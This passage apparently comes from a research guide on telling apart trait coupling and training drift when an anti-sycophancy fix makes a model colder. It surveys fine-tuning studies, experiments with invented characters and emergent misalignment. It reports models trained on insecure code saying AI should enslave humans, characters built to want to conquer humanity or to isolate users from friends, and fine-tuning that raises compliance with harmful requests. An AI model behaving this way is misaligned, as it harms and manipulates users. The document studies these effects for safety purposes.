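A developer can start by training a copy of the old model only on the anti-flattery data. If the copy becomes less warm, the fix alone is enough to lower warmth. If warmth stays the same, something else in the update probably lowered it, though the fix might have contributed when combined with other training.

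The copy trained on the fix needs a control copy trained on neutral answers. Both should use the same training method, the same number of examples and similar questions, so that they differ only in what the answers teach. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 1,000 questions about extreme sports. They trained copies of four models on dangerous answers and separate copies on harmless answers to the same questions, each with three random seeds (numbers that set the random choices in training). The copies trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, while those trained on harmless answers did so less than 0.5% of the time.

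Harmless and dangerous training looked more alike inside the models. Nghiem and colleagues tracked how far the models' internal activity moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty. Harmless training moved it 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. Kaplan used the same code on a newer Qwen model and found that training on correct medical advice shifted its "power-seeking" reading without making its behaviour worse. Harmful content then added a further shift about half as large. A developer who saw only that the fix had moved an internal warmth reading could therefore easily mistake the general drift caused by training for coupling.

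It is easy to choose the wrong training method for the control, or the wrong model to write its neutral answers. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems and measured traits such as narcissism. At small and medium amounts of training, most shifts were within the margin of error, but ordinary fine-tuning on example answers produced the largest. With more training, a method that penalises departures from the original model led to less drift. In an early experiment on the choice of writer, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on answers that three other models had written without being asked to show any trait. They compared the Llama model's changes with the ways each writer already differed from it. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B, 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, and no better than chance for Nemotron. If a curt model writes the neutral answers, the control may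 turn cold as well.

The developer can also vary the strength of the fix. Kaplan trained every version on 6,000 examples and changed only the share of harmful answers. With reasoning off, the Qwen model's score on turning down unneeded resources fell by 5 points when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three-quarters and 43 when all were. A developer could mix anti-flattery examples with neutral ones in the same proportions. If warmth falls further each time sycophancy does, coupling becomes more plausible. If warmth falls by the same amount whatever the mixture, the cause is probably drift.

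Test results can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. With reasoning on, Kaplan's model showed no detectable change until 90% of the answers were harmful. The weights were the same with reasoning on or off, but reasoning kept most of the change out of the answers. A developer who tests only at high reasoning effort could miss a loss of warmth that users notice at low effort.

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) lowered and raised sycophancy in three Qwen models. To lower it, they trained the models on flattering answers while adding an internal signal associated with sycophancy. Because the signal was already present, the weights had less to learn, and the models flattered less once it was removed. Reversing the signal during training made them flatter more. In the largest model, the first method left sycophancy 53.5 percentage points lower than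 ordinary training on the same answers, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. Raising sycophancy barely changed refusals, and randomly chosen signals could increase refusals as much as the sycophancy signal did.

This is good evidence against a simple link between flattery and refusing harmful requests in these models. But the result changed when Wang and colleagues added a line to each request, using praise, trust or disappointment to urge the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattery then cut refusals by 7.8 to 27.7 points, and selected versions with the added signal recovered much of the loss. Two traits may therefore look independent on plain requests but still move together when a user applies pressure. These tests also don't cover refusals of harmless requests, which are what users complain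 about.

Finally, the developer can remove the fix by training M₋A, the copy that gets the whole update but with neutral data in place of the anti-flattery data. If M₋A is as warm as the model was before the update, the update would not have lowered warmth without the fix. Training the released model to flatter again takes less compute but is less informative, because the extra training causes further drift.

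### What happened to 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues' experiment shows roughly how much spillover and drift to expect. They studied 24 traits, including sycophancy, agreeableness, power-seeking, caring about the user and complying with harmful requests. They induced each trait in four ways: with a system prompt, with eight examples in the conversation, by fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for scoring high on the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before its developer trained it as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They didn't test system prompts on the base version or examples in the conversation on Nemotron.

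A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged the answers to at least 100 test questions per trait. It first decided whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait, and if so scored it from 0 to 100. The formula for spillover from trait A to trait B is, in plain terms,

S(A → B) = (average score on B after inducing A − average score on B before) / standard deviation of scores on B.

The averages use a logit scale, which stretches both ends of the range, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. Without this, a trait already near its limit would seem hardly able to change.

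Hunter and colleagues excluded runs that didn't move their target trait, which left 237. In the median run, the other traits moved on average 0.27 times as far as the target, and they moved further when the target did. Some individual effects were much larger and hard to anticipate. Fine-tuning for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations on average, and fine-tuning for cooperation made the models less caring toward the user and more compliant with harmful requests. The effects often ran in only one direction. In fine-tuning, the effect of training trait A on trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of training B on A. So even if training for warmth made a model more sycophantic, training against sycophancy wouldn't necessarily make it colder.

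Much of the spillover had little to do with the trait being targeted. To measure this drift, Hunter and colleagues predicted each trait's change from its average change when they trained the same model on other targets, ignoring the current target. For fine-tuning, this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual spillover. The best predictor they found, the spillover from the same fine-tuning run on the other two models, reached 0.71.

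They also trained three neutral copies of each model on data built the same way but designed to bring out "nothing in particular". These copies changed less, but often in the same direction. The table gives three of the largest drifts in Qwen3.5-9B, in standard deviations.

| Trait | Average change after fine-tuning on other traits | Average change after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
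| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Qwen3.5-9B was drifting back towards its base version. Its traits tended to rise where the base version scored higher and fall where it scored lower, with a correlation of 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. The correlation for neutral training was 0.43. A likely explanation is that developers add traits such as caring about the user late in training, and further fine-tuning weakens some of them.

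This makes drift a serious alternative to coupling as an explanation for a complaint about coldness, since the model showed less care for users whatever it was learning. Drift is a weaker explanation for a complaint about refusals. Both Hunter and colleagues and Kaplan found that drift made models refuse fewer harmful requests, so it would be more likely to hide a rise in refusals than to cause one. But refusals of harmless requests could change differently, and a commercial update may include training that preserves the assistant's character.

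The table also suggests that a neutral control can underestimate drift. Neutral training lowered Qwen's score for caring about the user by 0.34, but training on other traits lowered it by 0.99. An investigator who subtracted only the neutral figure might attribute the remaining 0.65 to coupling, even though it is an average effect of training on many different traits. Training a few copies against unrelated faults, such as long-windedness or poor formatting, would help prevent this mistake.

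The overall pattern is fairly secure because it rests on more than 200 runs, but the figure for any single pair of traits is not. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so an unusual spillover may be an accident of one run. They relied on one model to judge the answers. A second model agreed closely when it rescored 1,200 of them (a correlation of 0.92), but people made only spot checks. Most runs raised a trait, whereas a fix for flattery lowers one, and the study tested lowering only by fine-tuning on seven traits. The training sets of 50 examples were also far smaller than those for a commercial update.

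### A worked example

Suppose the fix lowers sycophancy by 1.2 standard deviations and warmth by 0.5, while a neutral control lowers warmth by 0.3 and leaves sycophancy unchanged. Then only the remaining 0.2 drop in warmth could be due to coupling.

A stronger fix would probably have moved warmth further, so it helps to express the result per unit of fix:

(−0.5 + 0.3) / −1.2 ≈ 0.17.

Warmth falls by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of reduction in sycophancy. Without the control, the ratio would have been 0.42. Hunter and colleagues' figure of 0.27 includes drift, so it is comparable to the uncorrected 0.42, which is high for an average trait but well within the range for single pairs of traits. If neutral training had also changed sycophancy, the investigator would subtract that change from the −1.2 measured for sycophancy.

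In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) used a ratio of this kind, called dose-adjusted coupling, for personality traits changed with prompts. They divided the change in each other trait by the change achieved in the target trait, not the change requested in the prompt. They did not calculate the ratio when the target had moved by 0.05 standard deviations or less. In one case, a prompt for high conscientiousness moved Llama's score by 0.008, with a margin of error from −0.26 to 0.29. A change of 0.1 in another trait would have given a ratio of 12.5, and even the sign of that ratio would have been uncertain.

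The ratio can also depend on direction. Feng and colleagues compared the models' ratios with the relationships between the same traits in 25,914 people. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the model and human figures was 0.34 when the prompts lowered a trait and 0.69 when they raised it. A developer who wants to know how reducing flattery affects warmth should therefore test that directly, rather than increase flattery and reverse the sign of the result. Comparisons between studies also need care, because one standard deviation among human respondents is not the same amount as one among a model's answers.

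The 0.2 fall in warmth also needs a margin of error. Testing more prompts captures only part of that error, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different models. If warmth varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, three runs with the fix and three neutral ones give a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.12. The 95% interval is then a fall of 0.44 to a rise of 0.04, so there may be no coupling. Detecting a true fall of 0.2 with 80% power would take about nine runs of each kind, and testing more prompts on each model would not reduce that number.

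The choice of control matters just as much. If warmth falls by an average of 0.45 instead of 0.3 in copies trained against other faults, only 0.05 of the drop is left to explain.

### Overlap in the training data

Even if the 0.2 remains after these checks, it could come from the training examples rather than from a link between the traits inside the model. If the people who wrote the anti-flattery data replaced "What a wonderful idea!" with "This won't work", they taught the model to be curt as well as honest. All four comparisons would then give the same results as real coupling, because removing the anti-flattery data would also remove the curt answers.

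Hunter and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data. They filtered their examples for overlap, but an answer in ordinary language always contains hints about several traits, and they couldn't cleanly separate the model's effects from those of the examples. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a method for choosing training examples, measures a similar overlap by checking whether the examples that improve the target also affect behaviour that the developer wants to preserve. In a test with medical exam questions, the overlap score was 0.77, meaning that most of the useful examples did both. The method preserved much more of the other behaviour but lost some medical accuracy.

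A developer can score the fix's training answers for warmth, rewrite the cold ones without adding flattery, and train again. If warmth fell 0.2 more than in the control with the original data but only 0.05 more with the rewritten data, the wording of the examples accounts for 0.15 of the drop. The other 0.05 is more likely to reflect coupling in the model, though the examples may still share subtler cues. Experiments that build a coupling on purpose can control such cues more tightly, because the researchers design the examples around the two traits.

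Users would notice the same coldness whether it came from the training data or from a link between the traits inside the model. Better examples can solve a problem in the data, but if the traits are linked, the developer may have to train warmth separately or accept some loss of it.

A general loss of ability can also look like a change in traits. A model that writes worse may be less good at comforting people, and one that rambles may get no usable score. After Kaplan fine-tuned the Qwen model on correct advice, on 30% of questions it used up its reasoning allowance without answering at least once, which the original almost never did. Wang and colleagues found that adding their signal at high strength made answers repetitive, which can lower a sycophancy score without making the model more independent. A standard knowledge test and a count of broken or missing answers are usually enough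 to detect a loss of ability.

### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the fix, but they can measure how both traits change over several updates. The changes at each update are more informative than the levels, because two traits that decline steadily for unrelated reasons will have similar levels over time. Suppose sycophancy falls in three updates and rises in two, and warmth moves in the same direction every time. If the traits were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The evidence for coupling would be stronger if the comparison traits didn't follow the same pattern. But warmth and sycophancy would also move together if the developer always trained warmth and flattery with the same reward.

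Outsiders also need measurements precise enough to detect a change in the trait. Kaplan lists several studies that track released models, including one that followed moral values across successive versions of 14 models, and points out that none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

An outsider can instead repeat the fix on an open-weight model, where they can make all four comparisons. Hunter and colleagues needed only 50 examples per trait for fine-tuning, and spillover was fairly similar across their three models, although two were versions of the same Qwen model. The training method makes a larger difference, as spillover from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from fine-tuning. Outsiders rarely know which method a company used for a particular fix, so they should try both, on models from at least two developers. If warmth falls by more than in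 the controls every time, coupling becomes a plausible explanation for the commercial model's loss of warmth, but that model's own training data could still be the cause.

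## What controlled training experiments show about coupled traits

Researchers who train models can choose the training data, train a matching control and repeat the experiment. Their experiments show what coupling looks like when nothing else is changing, so an investigator knows what to look for in a released model. In the experiment closest to the complaint about a flattery fix, researchers studied the same two traits in the opposite order, training for warmth and measuring sycophancy.

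### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT chats. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the new answers: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The data included as many refusals as factual, creative or technical answers, so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models as they were after the second pass.

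The test questions had checkable answers and covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was smallest on trivia (4.9) and largest on medicine (8.6). The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages. The gap in error rate between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

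To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, such as that the capital of France is London. Warm models made 6.8 points more errors than the original models on plain questions, and 12.1 points more when the user expressed both a wrong belief and an emotion. So about five points of the larger gap depended on the added belief and emotion. The other 6.8 points were ordinary inaccuracy, which a careless investigator could mistake for sycophancy.

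Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rate. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length.

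The researchers also asked three of the original models to be warm through a system prompt instead of further training. Errors often rose, by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b when users stated wrong beliefs, though the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after training. Drift can't explain these errors, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

### The cold control

Ibrahim and colleagues' most informative control was a set of models trained to be cold. They rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional style and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of comparisons.

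This control works because both copies should drift by about the same amount. Any harm from fine-tuning on these conversations should appear in both, while an effect of warmth should shrink or reverse in the cold copy. Let W and C be the changes in the error rate after warm and cold training. If drift adds d to both, and warmth adds as many errors (c) as coldness removes, then

W = d + c and C = d − c,

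so c = (W − C)/2 and d = (W + C)/2.

Suppose warm training raises errors by 8 points. If cold training also raises them by 8, coupling (c) is zero and the entire rise is drift (d). If cold training lowers them by 8, drift is zero and the entire rise is coupling. If cold training leaves them unchanged, the formula gives 4 points of coupling and 4 of drift, because the 4 points that coldness removes cancel the 4 that drift adds.

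The cold versions of Qwen-32b and GPT-4o made about as many errors as the originals, so drift may account for part of the rise in the warm versions. But drift can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions if it was similar in both. The assumption that warmth and coldness have equal and opposite effects may also be wrong. Cold answers were more direct too, and directness may help a model contradict a user whatever its tone. Training a neutral copy on the same conversations, with no change of style, would measure drift directly.

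*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used same-data controls and attributed much of the damage from fine-tuning on ShareGPT to distribution shift, a mismatch between the new training data and what the model learned from before, rather than to the warm rewriting. The effects of warmth also varied with the task, the model and the training method. These findings are compatible with the cold control, which leaves room for a good deal of drift, but they suggest that warmth itself accounts for less than the full 7.4 points.

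The comparison is also less well controlled for GPT-4o than for the open-weight models. Ibrahim and colleagues used identical settings to train the warm and cold versions of each open-weight model, but they trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate because its training was unstable. The cold GPT-4o's weights probably changed less as a result, and if so, it also drifted less.

None of this settles whether training against flattery makes a model colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested this with system prompts instead of training. A strictly factual prompt made four current models less sycophantic, but they then failed to give users appropriate validation in 8% to 42% of tests. Another prompt called for the same firmness with proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and by about half or more in the other three models, with at most two validation failures in 110 tests.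 The factual prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than the warmer prompt did. These models can evidently be both warm and fairly hard to sway, so when a fix for flattery makes a model cold, the developer should first check how the fix was written.

### Creating a link on purpose

Warmth and agreement often go together in human writing, so it is hard to tell where a model learned to link them. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Behavioral Couplings* by inventing their own links, using three made-up characters with two behaviours each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a friendly rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

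The researchers first trained a model on 1,000 documents about a character called Ducky, mixed with roughly the same amount of ordinary web text. The documents imitated encyclopedia entries, news articles, novels and other formats. The model learned to predict their text, as in its original training, and saw no examples of an assistant acting like Ducky.

Next, they trained it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours. For Ducky, these were basic science questions answered in the voice of a rubber duck.

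Finally, they tested the other behaviour by giving the model ten messages from users having trouble with a friend. They collected ten answers to each message and used another language model to count how many urged the user to give up the friendship for the assistant.

The untargeted behaviour never appeared in the original model, or in models trained only on the documents or only on the science answers. After training on both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers across the three characters and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. Two other judges rescored the same answers and found a range of 25% to 93%.

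The comparison also deals with overlap in the training data, which is hard to exclude in a commercial update. The same science answers had no such effect on a model that hadn't seen the documents, so any subtle hint of hostility to friendship in the answers couldn't have produced the effect on its own.

The documents might still have made the model discourage friendships after any further training. To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained copies of the Qwen model on similar questions with different answers. One copy explained science like a classroom teacher and another like Mickey Mouse. All the copies learned their new behaviour perfectly, but the untargeted behaviour appeared in only 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the character's own behaviour. The table also includes a later experiment, in which a third behaviour was linked to the first only through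 the second.

| Character | Trained behaviour | Untargeted behaviour | Untargeted behaviour after similar training | Third behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | Cats 0%, eagles 9% | Naming Gumi as its favourite city: 100% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics and computing | Wanting to conquer humanity | Artificial intelligence 0%, chemistry 10% | Wanting a Dyson sphere around the star Polaris: 71% |
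| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | Teacher 0%, Mickey Mouse 4% | Recommending whisky for classmates' birthdays: 64% |

This is a stricter control than neutral training because the copies train on the same kind of question and differ mainly in what the answers teach. To test a flattery fix this way, a developer could reuse the fix's prompts with answers that correct a different fault, such as repeating the user's question.

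The evidence is weaker for Acaciawl than for Quanquer and Ducky. The instructions for writing Acaciawl's documents stated that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia, so the model may have learned from the documents that those who prefer cats don't prefer acacias. The instructions for the other two contained no such rule.

Coupling didn't always work in reverse. When Hahm and colleagues trained the Qwen model on the second behaviour instead, the first appeared in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but never for Ducky. They suggest that the answers discouraging friendship were in an ordinary voice, so training on them may have taught the model not to sound like a duck, but they didn't test this. The published margins of error cover only random variation in the answers, so we don't know how much the percentages would change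 if someone repeated the training.

### Links through a third behaviour

Two behaviours can become linked even if no document describes them together. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents about another assistant, which wants to keep users to itself and recommends whisky as a birthday present for school classmates, hoping to cause trouble between friends. These documents don't mention ducks. After training on both sets of documents and then only on the duck's science explanations, the Qwen model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers.

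The first set links the duck's voice to discouraging friendships, and the second links discouraging friendships to whisky, so training on the voice also produced the whisky behaviour. Hahm and colleagues had a language model check all 8,098 documents for the three characters, and it found none that described the first and third behaviours (for the duck, the voice and whisky) together. Neither the documents alone nor the question-and-answer training alone produced the third behaviour.

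The wording of the instructions for Acaciawl's extra documents probably contributed to its 100% figure, since they called a love of acacias a "marker" of having Gumi, a South Korean city, as a favourite. The experiment also did not include a model trained on only the second set of documents, which would have shown whether the whisky recommendation depended on the first set.

Composition makes the source of a coupling hard to find. If the training data linked honesty to coldness through a third trait such as strictness, a developer who searched it for text that was both honest and cold might find none. Ordinary tests of the old model might also miss the link, because in Hahm and colleagues' models the documents alone left every behaviour at zero. The developer would have to push the model towards the targeted behaviour, by training on the fix or with a system prompt, and see what else changed.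 A system prompt was enough to bring out the directly linked behaviours in Hahm and colleagues' models.

A developer who knows what the untargeted behaviour is may be able to remove it. Hahm and colleagues trained the Qwen model away from each untargeted behaviour before teaching it the targeted one. The targeted behaviour then appeared in 98% to 100% of answers, and the untargeted one appeared in none.

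### The persona explanation

In the best-known case of narrow training with wide effects, no one deliberately trained the model to link the two traits. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none. They call this effect emergent misalignment, and its rate reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't show it either, so it was more than a loss of refusals. It also didn't appear when the users in the training examples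 asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, which means the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. A base model, never trained as an assistant, did show the effect, so it doesn't depend on developers' safety training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. As a model learns to predict text, it learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code favours malicious characters, along with their other traits. If the user requested the flaws, a helpful assistant would write the same code, so the character stays much the same.

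On this account, the model learned from the documents about a character who talks like a duck and dislikes friendships, and training it to talk like a duck led it to adopt that character. Training an assistant to flatter less could make it colder in the same way if the example answers sound more like a stern examiner than an honest friend.

*Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening the pattern made misaligned behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. The pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training drew on something the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns learned earlier may be easier for researchers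 to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

A simpler explanation is that two traits overlap inside the model. If similar patterns of activity represent warmth and compliance, pushing the model towards one also moves it towards the other. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this overlap after finding that generic warmth training made models less safe. The overlap was large in Llama-3.1-8B but already low in the Mistral and Qwen models before fine-tuning. The paper calls this analysis exploratory.

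Hahm and colleagues tested overlap more directly by adding the pattern for a targeted behaviour to the model's activity while it answered. In models trained on the documents, this brought out the untargeted behaviour at peak rates of 60% to 90% of answers. When they removed the part of the pattern that pointed towards the untargeted behaviour, the peak rates were still 60% to 80%. These peaks come from many settings with only ten answers each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but simple overlap doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

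The persona account also predicts that traits that go together in people will move together in models. The study of 24 traits by Hunter and colleagues supports this only weakly, since correlations from human psychology predicted the spillover from fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.32. Some results went the opposite way. For example, training for cooperation made the models less agreeable. The traits fell into the same three clusters in all three models. Sycophancy was in a cluster with narcissism and power-seeking, while agreeableness and caring about the user were in a different one. Flattery and kindness therefore seem to have moved largely independently in these models, which is evidence against a strong general link between them.

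The effect of the training method is harder to explain with the persona account, in which training selects a character. Fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning can both teach a model the same trait, so both should select roughly the same character. But the spillovers from the two methods were only modestly correlated. The effect of training trait B on trait A predicted the reverse effect moderately well with reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.56), but not with fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues call the persona account "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive".

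The account could still hold if the two methods give the model being trained different evidence about the assistant. Example answers written by another model carry that model's style along with the trait, while reinforcement learning rewards answers the model being trained wrote itself. But this makes the account harder to use, because a developer would have to know what every training example implies about the assistant's character to predict the side effects of a fix.

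### Recognising coupling in a commercial update

If a flattery fix lowers warmth because the two traits are coupled, warmth should fall more after training against flattery than after equally long training against another fault. The other training may also lower warmth somewhat. Even in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, similar training sometimes brought out the untargeted behaviour in about 10% of answers.

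The drop in warmth should also recur when the developer repeats the training, though its size may vary. Betley and colleagues repeated their training of a Qwen model with five random seeds, and the copies trained on insecure code consistently diverged from those trained on secure code. Ibrahim and colleagues found more errors in all five of their warm models. A drop in warmth that appears in only one of several runs is more likely to be due to chance variation in training.

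Finally, the fall should be absent, or much smaller, in neutral copies.

Outsiders can look for these signs only in open-weight models, and results from small models can mislead. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in GPT-4.1, so a small model may fail to show a coupling that a large one has. Fine-tuning can also damage a small model in ways that might be mistaken for coupling, as when Llama-8b lost general knowledge after warmth training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relationship, across several model families, between how strongly a trained persona appears on the kind of prompts used in training and how strongly it appears on other prompts. But this relationship describes how one persona spreads to new subjects, so a developer can't use it to predict which other traits will change.

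Experiments with invented characters are further from commercial practice. Hahm and colleagues' documents made up about half the words in the first stage of training, and the second stage followed immediately. In a commercial model's training data, any one character makes up a tiny fraction of the text, among many others. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs under those conditions. But a link such as the one between warmth and avoiding disagreement may appear throughout human writing, which would give a model many more chances to learn it than it had to learn about Ducky.

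The warmth experiments are closer to practice, and one of the models tested was GPT-4o. But companies use more elaborate training than a single round of fine-tuning, and may reward accuracy at the same time as warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that users may rarely express personal feelings when they ask factual questions, in which case the tests overstate the everyday effect.

Commercial training also creates patterns that resemble coupling. In *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning on people's preferences raised sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale and relationship-seeking by 0.63. The two traits may have risen together only because people rewarded both.

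## Comparing the change across the app, the API and other surfaces

An outsider who can't retrain a commercial model can still test it in several places. If warmth fell in the app, the coding tool, the API and another company's cloud, the new weights are the most likely cause, because all four use them. If it fell only in the app, the most likely cause is the app's product layer. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 fit this rule, since none affected the API, but either inference can be wrong.

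### Sending the same conversations everywhere

The investigator sends one set of recorded conversations to the chat app, the coding tool, the API with no added instructions, and the same snapshot on another company's cloud. The investigator notes the model name, date and settings for each answer. Scoring works as in a replay.

The app is the hardest of the four to test fairly. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their apps and their APIs. They opened new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, and used a clean browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question. They also turned off all tools except Gemini's web search, which couldn't be turned off, so they asked the model not to use it. They sent each prompt to the app and the API within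 seconds, to make an update between the two unlikely. They removed the app's formatting before scoring.

A clean account also removes things that may have caused the complaint. If saved memories made the assistant curt with one user, the problem won't appear on a new account. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which is about health advice, reports that companies don't document all of an app's settings, so researchers can't fully recreate the app through the API. The test is therefore worth repeating from the account of someone who complained, if that person agrees.

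Long conversations are also hard to compare across surfaces. Through the API, the investigator can supply both sides of a recorded conversation and ask for only the next answer. In an app, the investigator can usually type only the user's side, so the conversation diverges from the recording after the first reply. One solution is to have another language model play the user on every surface and respond to whatever the assistant writes.

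### Gaps that were there before the update

A model can behave differently in the app and through the API even when neither has been updated. Wang and colleagues measured sycophancy with 100 pairs of posts about personal disputes, where the second post reverses the moral positions in the first. A model that sides with the writer both times is flattering at least one of them, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model avoids this. Across seven systems, the score averaged 79.1% through the API and 67.2% in the app, the largest gap on any of the nine tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app.

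For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues also added a publicly circulated copy of the app's system prompt to the API requests. A higher score means less sycophancy.

| System | API, no added prompt | API with circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
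| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The prompt closed most of the gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it made Gemini more sycophantic than it was in the app and moved Opus's score further from its app score. Across all nine tests, it reduced the average gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature or reasoning effort on two of the tests didn't explain the gap either. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the app and the API were running the same version of each model.

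Because of these standing gaps, the investigator has to compare changes, not levels. The quantity of interest is

(app after − app before) − (API after − API before).

If refusals rise from 8% to 12% through the API and from 14% to 18% in the app, both rise by four points, so the difference between the two increases is zero. Someone who tested only after the update would see 12% and 18%, and might blame the app's new system prompt for a six-point gap that existed before the update.

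The "app before" figure is often missing, because an app may not let users go back to the old version. An investigator who expects updates should therefore test the app regularly. Wang and colleagues released a tool that does this automatically, though they warn that a provider's terms may restrict automated use of its app.

The change may differ in size between surfaces. In the table, GPT-5.4 Thinking scores 17.2 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but only 5.0 points higher in the app. These are different kinds of model rather than two versions of one, but an update could produce a similar gap. A smaller change in the app doesn't rule out new weights, because the app's instructions may weaken their effect.

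### What developers say stays fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the weights behind a pinned API name stay fixed but that their apps can change. In a June 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that the company would release a changed model under a new API name, with the explicit exception of chatgpt-4o-latest. In February 2026, an OpenAI employee said that pinned API models keep their weights, but that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can change when OpenAI edits a system prompt, alters a tool, adjusts the default thinking time or runs an experiment on some users. The employee added that the release notes leave out some small changes.

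According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the instructions in its Claude apps, and these updates don't apply to the API. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions. An investigator who pastes the published prompt into an API request may therefore not reproduce the chat a user complained about, especially if web search was on.

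Anthropic's *Models overview* states that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform, including other companies' clouds. AWS's *Available models* lists the same model names for Claude Platform on AWS as for Anthropic's own API. Amazon Bedrock, a separate service, adds a prefix, so claude-sonnet-4-6 becomes anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6. The investigator should match these names before comparing answers.

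These promises cover the weights, not the servers that run them, so a change on several surfaces can come from a serving fault. The app, the coding tool and the API may share servers or safety classifiers. If they do, a change on all three is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Testing on another company's cloud is a more independent check, but not a perfect one, since Anthropic's 2025 routing fault also affected a small share of requests on Amazon's cloud. Repeating the comparison over several days makes such faults easier to recognise.

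### One name, two models

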